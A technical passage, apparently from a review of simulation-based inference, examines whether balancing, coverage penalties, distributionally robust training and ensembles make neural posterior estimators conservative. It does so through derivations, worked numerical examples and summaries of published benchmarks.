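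Researchers can measure how sensitive a coverage test is by deliberately introducing an error, such as narrowing every posterior by 20% or making the estimator ignore part of the data, and checking whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, the original network's pass is only weak evidence that its posteriors are accurate.

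## Does balancing make an estimator conservative?

Balancing adds a penalty to the training loss that is meant to prevent overconfidence, whereas coverage tests can only detect it after training. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) introduced balancing for NRE. In its benchmarks, balanced estimators were conservative at every simulation budget. But an estimator can satisfy the condition the penalty encourages and still be badly overconfident.

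### The balancing condition

NRE trains a classifier to tell genuine pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones. Write d(θ, x) for the exact classifier and d̂(θ, x) for the trained one. The trained classifier is balanced if

E_joint[d̂(θ, x)] + E_shuffled[d̂(θ, x)] = 1,

where the first average is over genuine pairs, drawn from p(θ, x), and the second is over shuffled pairs, drawn from p(θ) p(x). If the output averages 0.7 on genuine pairs, for example, it has to average 0.3 on shuffled ones.

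The exact classifier always satisfies this condition. Its output is p(θ, x) / [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)], so the sum of the two averages is

∫∫ [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)] d(θ, x) dθ dx = ∫∫ p(θ, x) dθ dx = 1.

Balanced NRE adds the squared violation of the condition to the usual cross-entropy loss:

−E_joint[log d̂] − E_shuffled[log(1 − d̂)] + λ (E_joint[d̂] + E_shuffled[d̂] − 1)².

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact classifier minimises the cross-entropy and has zero penalty, so it also minimises the new loss. In principle, balancing therefore does not reduce accuracy when simulations are unlimited. It takes a few extra lines of code and almost no extra computation.

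### What the theorem proves

Delaunoy and colleagues prove that any balanced classifier satisfies

E_joint[d(θ, x) / d̂(θ, x)] ≥ 1.

The proof has three steps.

1. By the balancing condition, the function m(θ, x) = [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)] d̂(θ, x) integrates to one. It is never negative, so it is a probability density.
2. The KL divergence from p(θ, x) to m is therefore at least zero. The ratio p(θ, x)/m(θ, x) equals d/d̂, so E_joint[log(d/d̂)] ≥ 0.
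3. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. Hence log E_joint[d/d̂] ≥ 0, which gives the result.

The same argument for shuffled pairs gives E_shuffled[(1 − d)/(1 − d̂)] ≥ 1. The paper interprets the two results to mean that a balanced classifier tends to be less confident than the exact one. Its outputs tend to be too low on genuine pairs and too high on shuffled ones, which would put the estimated posterior between the prior and the exact posterior.

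But both inequalities hold only on average over all pairs, as the paper acknowledges, so d̂ can exceed d for most genuine pairs if it is far enough below d for a few others. A genuine pair can also contain an unlikely parameter value, and a low output for such a pair makes the posterior narrower.

### A balanced classifier can be overconfident

A small example shows how this can happen. (These numbers, and the other worked examples below, are original calculations, not published results.) Suppose the parameter is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability, and the observation matches it 80% of the time. The exact posterior therefore gives the matching value a probability of 0.80. Parameter and observation match in 80% of genuine pairs but only half of shuffled ones, so a classifier that outputs a for matches and b for mismatches is balanced if

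(0.8a + 0.2b) + (0.5a + 0.5b) = 1.3a + 0.7b = 1.

The table compares five classifiers. The posterior probabilities are the ratio d̂/(1 − d̂) times the prior, rescaled to sum to one.

| Classifier | Output on matches | Output on mismatches | Sum of the two averages | Penalty (λ = 100) | Posterior probability of the matching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.615 | 0.286 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
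| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 0.565 | 0.412 | 1.023 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Overconfident | 0.655 | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Overconfident but balanced | 0.715 | 0.100 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

The third and fourth rows show why balancing often helps. The two classifiers' posterior probabilities are equally far from 0.80, but the penalty is about 14 times as large for the overconfident classifier as for the cautious one. The overconfident classifier's cross-entropy is only 0.11 above the minimum, and its penalty is much larger than that, so adding the penalty discourages this error much more strongly than cross-entropy alone.

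The last row shows that balance doesn't imply conservativeness. That classifier's balancing penalty is zero, yet it gives the matching value a probability of 0.96. Its 95% region contains only that value and covers the truth 80% of the time. The theorem still holds because d/d̂ is 0.86 on matches and 2.86 on mismatches, which averages 1.26 over genuine pairs. The average is above 1 only because of the mismatches, where the classifier's low output contributes to the posterior's overconfidence.

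With unlimited simulations, training would still rule out this classifier because its cross-entropy is 0.12 above the minimum. When simulations are scarce, the cross-entropy is less reliable, and the penalty would not help.

The classifier in the last row can be balanced because NRE doesn't require the estimated posterior to add up to one. Before rescaling, its two posterior probabilities add up to 1.31. If an estimator's probabilities must add up to one and it must treat both observations alike, only the exact posterior and the prior are balanced in this example. If it can treat the observations differently, its errors for one can cancel its errors for the other. For example, an estimator that gives the matching value a probability of 0.65 after one observation and about 0.86 after the other is balanced, but it is overconfident whenever the second observation occurs.

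### Why balancing may fail when each observation says little

The missing constraint matters most when a single observation carries little information. Suppose the observation now matches the parameter only 55% of the time, so the exact ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. Multiplying both log ratios by 5.7 gives outputs of 0.633 and 0.354. The two averages add up to 1.001, so the penalty is practically zero, but the posterior probability of the matching value rises from 0.55 to 0.76.

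The same thing happens in general when the data are weakly informative. The exact log ratio is then slightly positive on average for genuine pairs and negative by nearly the same amount for shuffled pairs. Near 0.5, the classifier's output is almost a straight-line function of the log ratio, so the effects of these two averages on the output cancel whatever the multiplier.

This might explain why balanced NRE did not remove the overconfidence in the lensing study by Jarugula and colleagues, where the correction factor of 0.175 is the inverse of 5.7. A single lens image contains little information about dark energy, so the penalty may have been unable to detect the overconfidence. The study didn't test this explanation, and small biases that add up over many lenses may also have contributed.

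### The 2022 experiments

Delaunoy and colleagues compared ordinary and balanced NRE on six of the seven problems from the founding coverage study, leaving out the stellar streams. As in that study, they trained five networks per method at each simulation budget, from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. They set λ to 100 throughout and measured coverage on 10,000 new simulations.

Ordinary NRE was often overconfident, especially with few training simulations. Balanced NRE was conservative on all six problems at every training-set size tested. Each test used 10,000 simulations, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance in the test data. However, the result is an average over five networks, and an individual network could do worse.

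Balancing lost some information. At small budgets, balanced NRE placed less density on the true parameters than ordinary NRE did, though still more than the prior did. The loss, which the paper describes as small, disappeared as the budget grew.

To see where the loss came from, the researchers split the expected squared distance between posterior samples and the true parameter into two parts:

- the variance of the posterior around its own mean, and
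- the squared distance from that mean to the true parameter, which they call the bias.

On the Weinberg problem, balancing increased the variance of the posteriors, as intended, but also slightly increased their bias, making their centres a little less accurate. Both differences shrank with more simulations, and the other problems showed the same pattern.

These experiments, like those in the original study, covered only problems with a few parameters, and the researchers say the benefits in higher dimensions have not yet been tested.

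### How strong should the penalty be?

A single value of λ worked on all six problems, but the best value depends on the problem. On the Weinberg problem with 1,024 simulations, Delaunoy and colleagues tried values from 1 to 32,768. The posteriors were overconfident for small λ and became conservative at about 25. At about 1,000, they started to collapse to the prior.

In theory, a larger λ should do no harm, because the exact classifier has no penalty. In practice, training estimates the two averages from a small batch of pairs at each step. If B is the true sum of the averages and B̂ the estimate from one batch, the expected penalty is

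λ E[(B̂ − 1)²] = λ (B − 1)² + λ Var(B̂).

The last term is positive even for the exact classifier, because its outputs vary from pair to pair. A large λ therefore favours a classifier that always outputs 0.5, which has no such variation and gives a posterior equal to the prior.

The two-value example shows roughly how large this effect is. With batches of 256 pairs, half of them genuine, as in the experiments, Var(B̂) is about 0.00035 for the exact classifier. Its cross-entropy is 0.10 lower than the constant classifier's. At λ = 100, batch noise cancels about a third of this advantage. When λ exceeds about 290, the constant classifier has the lower expected loss.

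Some of the conservatism that balancing produces may come from batch noise rather than the balancing condition. This noise depends on the batch size, not the simulation budget, so larger batches should reduce it. Increasing the batch size at a fixed λ could show how much of the gain in coverage remains when there is less noise.

Delaunoy and colleagues recommend starting with a small λ and increasing it until the estimator is conservative. This is sensible, but it uses a coverage test to choose the network, so the final test needs new simulations.

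### Balancing as a condition on the base rate

Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, give a simpler interpretation of the penalty. Half of all training pairs are genuine. Let w be the classifier's average output over all pairs, which is the share it predicts to be genuine. The chi-squared divergence between the true shares (½, ½) and the predicted shares (w, 1 − w) is

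(w − ½)²/½ + (½ − w)²/½ = (2w − 1)².

Since 2w is the sum of the two averages in the balancing condition, this divergence equals the balancing penalty before multiplication by λ. A balanced classifier is therefore one that correctly estimates the overall share of genuine pairs.

The balancing condition is weak. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster whose predictions average 30% satisfies the equivalent condition. A cautious forecaster could do this by predicting 30% every day, and an extremely overconfident one could do it by predicting 100% on a random 30% of days and 0% on the rest.

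Under this interpretation, the classifier's total error, measured by KL divergence, is the sum of the error in the overall share of genuine pairs and a remainder. Ordinary training already penalises both, and the balancing penalty puts extra weight on the error in the overall share.

### Extending the penalty to NPE

NPE has no classifier, but one can construct one from its output. The estimated ratio of likelihood to evidence is q(θ | x)/p(θ), and the corresponding classifier is

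d̂(θ, x) = q(θ | x) / [q(θ | x) + p(θ)].

Balanced NPE computes this quantity for genuine and shuffled pairs and adds the same penalty to the NPE loss. The 2023 paper also applies balancing to contrastive ratio estimation, in which the network identifies which of several parameter values, if any, generated the data.

A normalizing flow always integrates to one, so balanced NPE cannot become overconfident the way the balanced classifier in the table did. In the weakly informative example, a normalized posterior that assigned a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.55 would give a balancing sum of 0.94 instead of the required 1, and so incur a clear penalty. In theory, balancing should therefore constrain NPE more tightly than NRE.

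Balance was harder to enforce in practice. Delaunoy and colleagues tested balanced versions of NPE, NRE and contrastive ratio estimation on five problems, again with λ = 100 and five networks per budget. Four came from the earlier experiments (SLCP, Weinberg, Lotka–Volterra and spatial SIR). The fifth was Two Moons, an artificial two-parameter problem whose posterior is two separate crescents.

Judged by the median of the five networks, the balanced methods were mostly conservative on the first four problems. On Two Moons, every method was overconfident, with or without balancing. As before, the balanced methods lost some information at small budgets but became about as informative as the ordinary ones as the budget grew. On SLCP, however, balanced NPE's posteriors stayed wider than those of ordinary NPE.

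With few simulations, the flows also remained far from balanced on SLCP and Weinberg, despite the penalty. The paper suggests this is because a flow has to learn the shape of the prior, whereas a ratio estimator multiplies by the known prior. The researchers therefore tried starting the flow close to the prior, which is perfectly balanced. They added a fixed transformation that maps the normal distribution to the uniform prior, and chose starting weights so that the other transformations changed almost nothing.

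This reduced the balancing error, and with enough simulations the flow still learned an informative posterior. The fixed transformation also keeps all of the estimated probability inside the prior's limits.

The penalty requires a normalized density, or at least a ratio estimator whose optimum is the exact ratio. Some ratio methods learn the ratio only up to an unknown factor, so their optimum needn't be balanced, and the penalty could push them away from it. Delaunoy and colleagues note that one cannot compute the penalty for methods that only produce samples.

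### Precise data weaken the penalty

The failure on Two Moons may occur because its crescents are very thin compared with the prior, and the balancing condition only weakly constrains the width of a very narrow posterior.

Suppose a single parameter has a uniform prior, and the exact posterior is normal and far from the prior's edges. The estimated posterior has the right centre but only 70% of the exact posterior's width, so its 95% region covers the truth 83% of the time. The table shows how the penalty changes as the posterior becomes narrower relative to the prior.

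| Exact posterior's standard deviation ÷ prior range | Coverage of the estimated 95% region | Sum of the two averages | Penalty (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 83% | 0.948 | 0.27 |
| 1/1,000 | 83% | 0.981 | 0.035 |
| 1/10,000 | 83% | 0.994 | 0.003 |

The overconfidence is the same in every row, but the penalty almost vanishes. The classifier's output is close to 1 where the estimated density is far above the prior density, and falls to near 0 only far from the centre, where the estimated density drops below the prior density. The narrower the posterior, the further out this happens relative to the posterior's width, and the fewer true values lie beyond that point.

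For comparison, this error raises the NPE loss by 0.16 in all three rows. Adding the penalty would therefore discourage overconfidence considerably more than the NPE loss alone does in the first row, but hardly more in the last.

More parameters can weaken the penalty too. For two independent parameters, each with the widths in the first row, coverage of the joint region falls to 77%, but the sum of the averages rises to 0.97. This matters because researchers often use NPE for problems with many parameters and precise data. A larger λ could compensate, but it would also increase batch noise.

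This explanation of the Two Moons result is uncertain. The flow or classifier may instead have had trouble learning the shape of the crescents. Increasing λ on this problem, with larger batches to limit the noise, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The inventors' later assessment

In the thesis that brings this work together, Delaunoy treats the theorems as an intuition for why balancing works, not as a guarantee. They hold only on average and concern the classifier's outputs, not coverage. They also involve averages of ratios, which differ from ratios of averages. No result yet connects the balancing condition directly to coverage or posterior width.

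The thesis also says that balancing can be problematic when very few simulations are available. One likely reason is that training measures balance on the same simulations it uses to fit the network. A classifier that has memorised those simulations outputs nearly 1 on average for genuine pairs and nearly 0 for the others. These averages add up to about 1, so the penalty is close to zero and does not detect the memorisation. On new simulations, the same classifier would give many genuine pairs a low output and would no longer be balanced.

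A researcher whose simulator takes hours per run may have only a few hundred simulations. The 2022 experiments don't show how balancing performs with so few, since their smallest budget was 1,024. For such cases, Delaunoy turned to Bayesian neural networks, which treat the network's weights as uncertain and need no penalty.

Measuring the balance on held-out simulations would at least reveal the problem. This doesn't require knowing the exact posterior, and a sum well below 1 would be a warning sign. A sum close to 1 would be much less informative, since the prior, the exact posterior and some badly overconfident estimators all have sums close to 1.

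At the time of the thesis, balancing had little influence on applied work. Most applied researchers used NPE, not NRE, and Delaunoy notes that papers reporting overconfidence mostly kept their original method. Some later studies have used balancing, including the electricity-market study by Pirlet and colleagues. That study estimates 24 unknown costs, far more parameters than any of the 2022 or 2023 benchmarks had, so those benchmarks are weak evidence that balancing made its posteriors conservative.

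## Can a coverage penalty or worst-case training prevent overconfidence?

Balancing works indirectly, through a condition that some overconfident estimators also satisfy. Two later methods are more direct. One adds the coverage error to the training loss, and the other trains the network on the worst of many datasets that resemble the simulations. Both reduced overconfidence in published tests, but each failed on at least one problem, and neither gives a guarantee that researchers can use.

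### Adding coverage to the training loss

*Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) turns the expected-coverage test into a penalty. For each simulated pair in a training batch, u is the share of the estimated posterior's probability mass where the density is lower than at the true parameter. The 95% region contains the true parameter whenever u is at least 0.05.

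If coverage is right at every level, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the N values in a batch are sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th value, u₍ᵢ₎, should be close to i/N. In a batch of 100, the fifth-lowest value should be about 0.05. If that value is 0.01, too many true parameters are in the tails of their posteriors.

The two-sided penalty counts errors in both directions:

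(1/N) Σ (i/N − u₍ᵢ₎)².

The one-sided penalty counts only values that are too low, which indicate overconfidence:

(1/N) Σ max(i/N − u₍ᵢ₎, 0)².

Training minimises the usual NPE or NRE loss plus λ times one of these penalties. The usual loss is still needed because an estimator that always returns the prior has no coverage error.

Networks learn by following gradients, but ranks don't have useful gradients because they are counts. A small change in the network's weights usually leaves a count unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Falkiewicz and colleagues solve this problem in three steps.

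- They compute the counts exactly, but calculate gradients as if each jump were a short ramp.
- They replace sorting with a smooth approximation.
- They draw samples from the prior instead of the estimated posterior, and weight each by q(θ | x)/p(θ). This avoids having to run MCMC during training for NRE.

The tests used six problems from the original coverage study, with eight simulation budgets, 10,000 test pairs and λ = 5. Coverage was averaged over five networks. With the one-sided penalty, NRE was conservative in every case except SLCP with 1,024 simulations. It typically placed more density on the true parameters than balanced NRE did, and its results varied less between training runs.

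For NPE, the penalty failed on the gravitational-wave problem at every simulation budget. Falkiewicz and colleagues expect a larger λ to fix both failures, but they don't report testing this. On the queueing problem, extreme values in the data made training difficult at the four largest budgets, and accuracy fell as the number of simulations rose.

The two-sided penalty did worse than the one-sided penalty. It produced less accurate posteriors, and its coverage curves were S-shaped, with overconfidence at low credibility levels and conservatism at high ones.

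### What the coverage penalty can miss

The penalty measures coverage on the same simulations the network is trained on. In the earlier regression example with 40 simulations, the fitted variance equals the average squared error on the training pairs, so the 95% regions cover about 95% of the training parameters and the penalty is close to zero. On new data, they cover only 67%.

Drawing samples from the prior creates another problem when the data are precise. Falkiewicz and colleagues use 16 draws per pair. If none of the draws has a higher density than the true parameter, the estimated u is exactly 1, and every credible region appears to contain the true parameter.

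Suppose again that the exact posterior is normal and far from the edges of a uniform prior, and that the estimate has the right centre but 70% of the right width. The table shows λ times the one-sided penalty, with λ = 5 (original calculation).

| Exact posterior's standard deviation ÷ prior range | Penalty with exact ranks | Penalty with 16 prior draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.075 | At most about 0.02 |
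| 1/1,000 | 0.075 | Less than 0.001 |

The balancing penalty fades as the posterior narrows. A coverage penalty avoids this weakness in principle, but in practice it also fades when it uses 16 draws from the prior. Drawing from the posterior instead should help for NPE, which can sample its own posterior with little compute.

Noisy ranks may also explain the S-shaped curves. With few useful draws, the estimated values of u bunch near 0 and 1 even for an exact posterior. To spread them evenly, training has to push the true values towards the middle, which produces overconfidence at low levels and conservatism at high ones. Falkiewicz and colleagues found that using more draws with the one-sided penalty moved coverage closer to the stated level and improved accuracy, but they didn't test whether more draws would remove the S shape.

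A coverage test is also weaker evidence about a network that was trained to pass it. Lipp and colleagues criticize expected-coverage plots but also propose a training objective that encourages coverage. Whatever the training objective, the final check should include a different kind of test, such as a local one.

### Training for the worst case

Laplante and colleagues instead try to prevent the overfitting that makes small simulation budgets risky. Their method, DRO-NPE, uses distributionally robust optimisation, which allows for the possibility that the training data are unrepresentative.

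1. Treat the n simulated pairs as a distribution that gives each pair a probability of 1/n.
2. Consider every distribution that one could make by moving this probability a root-mean-square distance of at most ε. This distance is called the Wasserstein distance.
3. For a given set of network weights, find the distribution in this set with the highest average loss.
4. Choose the weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible.

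An overfitted network has narrow density peaks at the training pairs, so its loss rises sharply if the pairs move slightly. The loss rises less for a smoother, wider posterior.

Searching for the worst distribution at every training step would be slow, so Laplante and colleagues approximate it. Write zᵢ for the pair (θᵢ, xᵢ) and gᵢ for the gradient of its loss, −log q(θᵢ | xᵢ), with respect to zᵢ. Moving the pair by a small step δᵢ raises its loss by about gᵢ · δᵢ. The most harmful way to use the allowed distance is to move each pair along its own gradient, and to move pairs with steep gradients further. This raises the average loss by ε times the root-mean-square gradient, so the training objective becomes

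average loss + ε √[(1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ‖²].

A normal posterior shows how this widens the estimate (original calculation). Suppose the estimated mean changes by b for each unit of x, and its root-mean-square error on the training pairs is τ. If b is fixed, ordinary NPE sets the variance to τ², while the new objective sets it to

σ² = τ² + 2ετ√(1 + b²).

With τ = 1, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, the posterior becomes 13% wider. If τ is also the error on new data, coverage of the 95% region rises to 97.4%. More simulations do not remove the extra width, so ε should shrink as the simulation budget grows. The penalty also pushes b towards smaller values, which makes the estimate respond less to the data.

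### A measure that the prior does not pass

Because errors on different datasets can cancel in ordinary expected coverage, Laplante and colleagues define a stricter measure. Let c(x) be the exact posterior's probability of the estimated region for data x. Their KL-based miscoverage is

E[c(x) log(c(x)/(1 − α)) + (1 − c(x)) log((1 − c(x))/α)].

This compares c(x) with 1 − α for each dataset before averaging, so it is zero only if the region contains a fraction 1 − α of the exact posterior for almost every dataset.

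If a parameter has a standard normal prior and is measured once with an error of standard deviation 1, the prior's 95% region (−1.96 to 1.96) contains 99.4% of the exact posterior when the reading is 0 but only 74% when it is 3. The prior still passes an ordinary coverage test because these differences average out across readings. They don't average out in the KL-based measure, so the prior fails that test.

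A wrong posterior can still have zero KL-based miscoverage at every level. The estimate in the earlier folded-normal example does, because each of its highest-density regions contains the right share of the exact posterior's probability.

A related measure, KL-based miscalibration, compares the whole distribution of ranks for each dataset with a uniform distribution, then averages over datasets. If the ranks are those of the estimated density, this measure is at least as large as the miscoverage at any level.

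Computing either measure exactly requires the exact posterior. Laplante and colleagues therefore estimate miscalibration by training a classifier to distinguish real ranks from uniform random numbers. They have few validation pairs, so they replace the data x with a single number, the total variance of the estimated posterior. The classifier is a logistic regression with one term for the rank and one for this variance.

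This simplification undoes much of the improvement. If an estimator always returns the prior, its variance is the same for every dataset and its ranks are uniform overall, so neither helps the classifier and the estimated miscalibration is about zero. The regression also has no interaction term between rank and variance, so overconfidence on some datasets can cancel conservatism on others, as in an ordinary coverage test. Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifications can make the score less sensitive.

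### Why the theorem gives no usable guarantee

By the main theorem, if ε is large enough, then with high probability every network's worst-case loss is at least as high as its expected loss on new simulations. Up to a constant, this expected loss is an upper bound on both KL-based measures. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on miscoverage.

The difficulty is the size of ε. Laplante and colleagues compare three ways of choosing it for Two Moons with 1,024 simulations. (Bootstrapping means resampling the simulations to estimate how far they are from the distribution that produced them.)

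| Method | ε | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with known constants, 95% probability | 8.90 | Almost none |
| Bootstrapping | 0.129 | 34 seconds |
| Validation on held-out simulations | About 0.001 | Over 1,000 seconds |

The formula assumes that all the simulations lie in a four-dimensional box, but the box is only known to hold at least 95% of them. The box's longest diagonal is 4.48, so an ε of 8.90 allows every distribution in the box, and training against all of them would be pointless. Even with 16,384 simulations, the formula gives an ε of 5.11, which is still larger than the diagonal.

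Adding simulations shrinks the theorem's radius very slowly. When the parameters and data together have d > 4 dimensions, the radius is proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of simulations. The Lotka–Volterra problem has 24 dimensions, so halving the radius would take about 17 million times as many simulations.

Laplante and colleagues therefore choose ε by validation. For Two Moons, this value is about a hundredth of the bootstrap estimate, so the true distribution is probably well outside the set used in training, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

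The gradient approximation also leaves out a term proportional to ε². Laplante and colleagues expect this term to be negligible in most cases, and show that for a fixed network it vanishes if ε shrinks fast enough as the number of simulations grows. But an ε large enough for the theorem to apply may make the term large.

Even a valid bound would not certify a particular network's coverage, because converting the worst-case loss into a coverage error requires knowing the spread of the exact posterior. The same is true of the loss on held-out simulations. The theorem explains why the method might work, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

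### The 2026 comparison

Laplante and colleagues compared ordinary NPE, balanced NPE, NPE with the one-sided coverage penalty, and DRO-NPE on four problems, using five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations. Three of the problems appeared in earlier sections, though here SLCP has five unknown parameters, which is all of them, and Lotka–Volterra has four. In the fourth problem, inverse kinematics, the task is to infer the four settings of a robot arm from the position of its tip.

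All four methods used the same normalizing flow. Each result is an average over five training runs, with coverage measured on 500 test pairs.

| Problem | Ordinary NPE | Balanced NPE | Coverage penalty | DRO-NPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCP | Overconfident | Mostly conservative | Overconfident in some cases | Conservative |
| Lotka–Volterra | Overconfident | Overconfident at small budgets | Mostly conservative | Slightly overconfident at 1,024 simulations |
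| Two Moons | Nearly right on average, but variable | Conservative, too much so at large budgets | Mostly conservative | Nearly right |
| Inverse kinematics | Nearly right on average, but variable | Overconfident at small budgets, too conservative at large ones | Mostly conservative, some results missing | Nearly right |

Overall, DRO-NPE had the best record and also placed the most density on the true parameters, often more than ordinary NPE did, so it didn't achieve its coverage just by widening every posterior. With only 500 test pairs, coverage that looks nearly right could still be off by a percentage point or two.

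Balanced NPE was too conservative on Two Moons here, but overconfident in its inventors' tests. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, which evidently matter as much as the penalty.

The coverage penalty made training unstable, especially at larger budgets. When a run broke down, Laplante and colleagues kept the network from the last stable pass through the data, which gave those runs a form of early stopping that the other methods lacked. The paper's formula for the one-sided penalty has the opposite sign to the original formula, so as written it would penalise conservative ranks instead of overconfident ones. This is probably a misprint, since the networks trained with the penalty were mostly conservative.

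The comparison favours DRO-NPE in one respect, because Laplante and colleagues tuned its ε for each problem and budget but left the other two penalties at their recommended strengths. They later tuned each of those penalties in one setting where it had performed badly. Tuning the coverage penalty left coverage unchanged and slightly reduced accuracy. Tuning the balancing penalty improved accuracy substantially but coverage only modestly. Tuning therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though two settings are a small sample.

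The final test used simulated universes from CAMELS, a public cosmology dataset. The networks inferred the density of matter and the strength of its clustering from 39 summary statistics, with 900 simulations for training and 100 for testing. Ordinary NPE was severely overconfident, and balanced NPE was still strongly overconfident. The coverage penalty did better, but its coverage remained below the stated level throughout. DRO-NPE came closest to the correct coverage and was the most accurate.

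With 100 test universes, the standard error of the measured coverage is about two percentage points at the 95% level and five at the 50% level. Repeating the training five times doesn't reduce this error, because every run used the same test universes. The test is good evidence that DRO-NPE beats ordinary NPE when simulations are scarce, but weak evidence that DRO-NPE's coverage is correct.

### Early stopping and smaller networks

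Laplante and colleagues trained every method for 1,000 passes through the data without early stopping, to isolate the effect of each training objective. Most researchers would stop once the loss on held-out simulations stopped improving, so ordinary NPE probably looks worse in this comparison than it would in normal use.

In a test on Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, early stopping made the methods more conservative overall and improved accuracy for all but the coverage penalty, with an especially large gain for ordinary NPE. Smaller networks also tended to have better coverage and accuracy. DRO-NPE was less sensitive to network size than ordinary NPE, and its coverage was fairly good with or without early stopping.

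The most useful baseline would be a small network with early stopping, tested on all four problems. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much DRO-NPE improves on good ordinary practice.

Early stopping also has limits. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes a training run on a problem with 200 parameters and 10,000 simulations. The estimated posterior means improved for 337 passes through the data while calibration grew steadily worse, so no single stopping point would have given both the best means and the best calibration. This is only one run on an artificial problem, but the cause is the same as in the regression example, because the network learns the width of its posteriors from training errors that are too small.

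### Choosing ε and the cost of tuning

DRO-NPE's one notable failure in the main comparison was on Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, and a poor choice of ε may explain it. The method had only about 100 validation pairs for estimating miscalibration. When Laplante and colleagues changed the selection rule to favour larger values of ε, the posteriors became more conservative and slightly more accurate.

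They also tried choosing ε by the ordinary loss on held-out simulations. On SLCP and Lotka–Volterra, this tended to give somewhat more conservative posteriors than their own measure, with good accuracy. The held-out loss seems the better choice for a researcher who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence, and it doesn't require training a classifier. Choosing ε by the ordinary coverage error at the 95% level worked less well, because that error kept falling as ε grew, which favoured posteriors that were too wide.

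For a fixed ε, DRO-NPE takes about 1.25 times as long to train as ordinary NPE on a GPU and twice as long on a CPU. Tuning ε takes much longer because each candidate value requires training a new network. On Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, ordinary NPE took 73 seconds, DRO-NPE with a fixed ε took 93, and the full procedure with ten candidate values took 1,521. But if each simulation takes an hour, producing the training data takes 43 days on one processor, and the full procedure's 25 minutes adds little to the total.

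## Do ensembles and Bayesian neural networks widen the regions enough?

A trained network's posterior reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not about the network's own weights. Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks also account for uncertainty about the weights by averaging over many possible networks. In published tests, both methods usually raised coverage, but some ensembles were still overconfident. Only one version of the Bayesian neural networks was consistently conservative, and its posteriors were much less informative when simulations were scarce.

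### What a single network leaves out

In the SIR example, noisy readings leave some uncertainty about the infection rate β. The exact posterior describes this uncertainty, which would remain even with unlimited simulations. A researcher with only 500 simulations is also uncertain about the posterior itself, because many settings of the network's weights fit those simulations about equally well but give different posteriors for new data. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty about the parameter given the data "aleatoric" and uncertainty about the network "epistemic".

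Let D be the training simulations and w the network's weights. To account for both kinds of uncertainty, one averages the network's output over all plausible weights:

p(θ | x, D) = ∫ q(θ | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Here p(w | D) is the weight posterior, the probability distribution over the weights after training. Ordinary NPE uses a single w, so it misses the uncertainty from finite training data, a limitation that *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes for single estimates in general.

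The textbook prediction interval for linear regression performs this average exactly, but for neural networks every practical method approximates it.

### Averaging independently trained networks

The simplest approximation is a deep ensemble. One trains M networks on the same simulations, each from different random starting weights, and averages their posteriors:

q̄(θ | x) = (1/M) Σ q_m(θ | x).

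To draw a sample, one picks a network at random and samples from its posterior. For NRE, averaging the estimated ratios and multiplying by the prior gives the same distribution.

The variance of the averaged posterior is the average variance of the members plus the variance of their means. The ensemble is therefore wider than its typical member whenever the members have different means.

An original calculation shows how much an ensemble can help. Suppose the exact posterior is normal with standard deviation 1. Each network's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.8, and its mean has a random error with standard deviation 0.5.

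| Estimator | Reported standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% region |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.80 | 84% |
| Five networks, independent errors | About 0.92 | About 92% |
| Very many networks, independent errors | 0.94 | 94% |
| Very many networks, half of the error variance shared | 0.87 | 89% |
| Any number of networks, all with the same error | 0.80 | 84% |

If the networks' errors are independent, averaging largely cancels the errors in the means, and the disagreement between networks widens the region. Coverage stays slightly below 95% even for a very large ensemble, because this widening doesn't fully compensate for each network's region being too narrow. If all the networks make the same error, their outputs are identical, so averaging changes nothing.

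The members of a deep ensemble train on the same simulations, so they probably share some error. The earlier regression example with 40 simulations is an extreme case. Least squares has only one solution there, so every member would have the same weights and coverage would stay at 67%. Neural networks have many solutions, so ensemble members do differ, but the differences come from the random starting weights and the order of training. They may not match the uncertainty caused by having few simulations.

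Bagging is meant to capture that uncertainty more directly by training each network on a different resample of the simulations, drawn with replacement. But each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct simulations. In the regression example, each network would have about 25 different simulations for fitting 20 weights, and would overfit even more.

### What the ensemble tests found

Hermans and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks for both amortized methods they studied. The deep ensembles always had higher coverage than the average single network, though some were still overconfident. Bagging didn't always raise coverage, which surprised Hermans and colleagues. They suggest that the smaller effective training sets may be responsible.

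They also varied the number of networks, but only for NRE on the SLCP problem. Larger ensembles had higher coverage there, for both bagging and deep ensembles. They built only one ensemble for each setting in the main comparison, so the results don't show how much coverage varies between ensembles with the same setting.

They hypothesize that coverage is higher because an ensemble captures part of the uncertainty about the network. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says that deep ensembles often work surprisingly well but are not guaranteed to cover the weight posterior.

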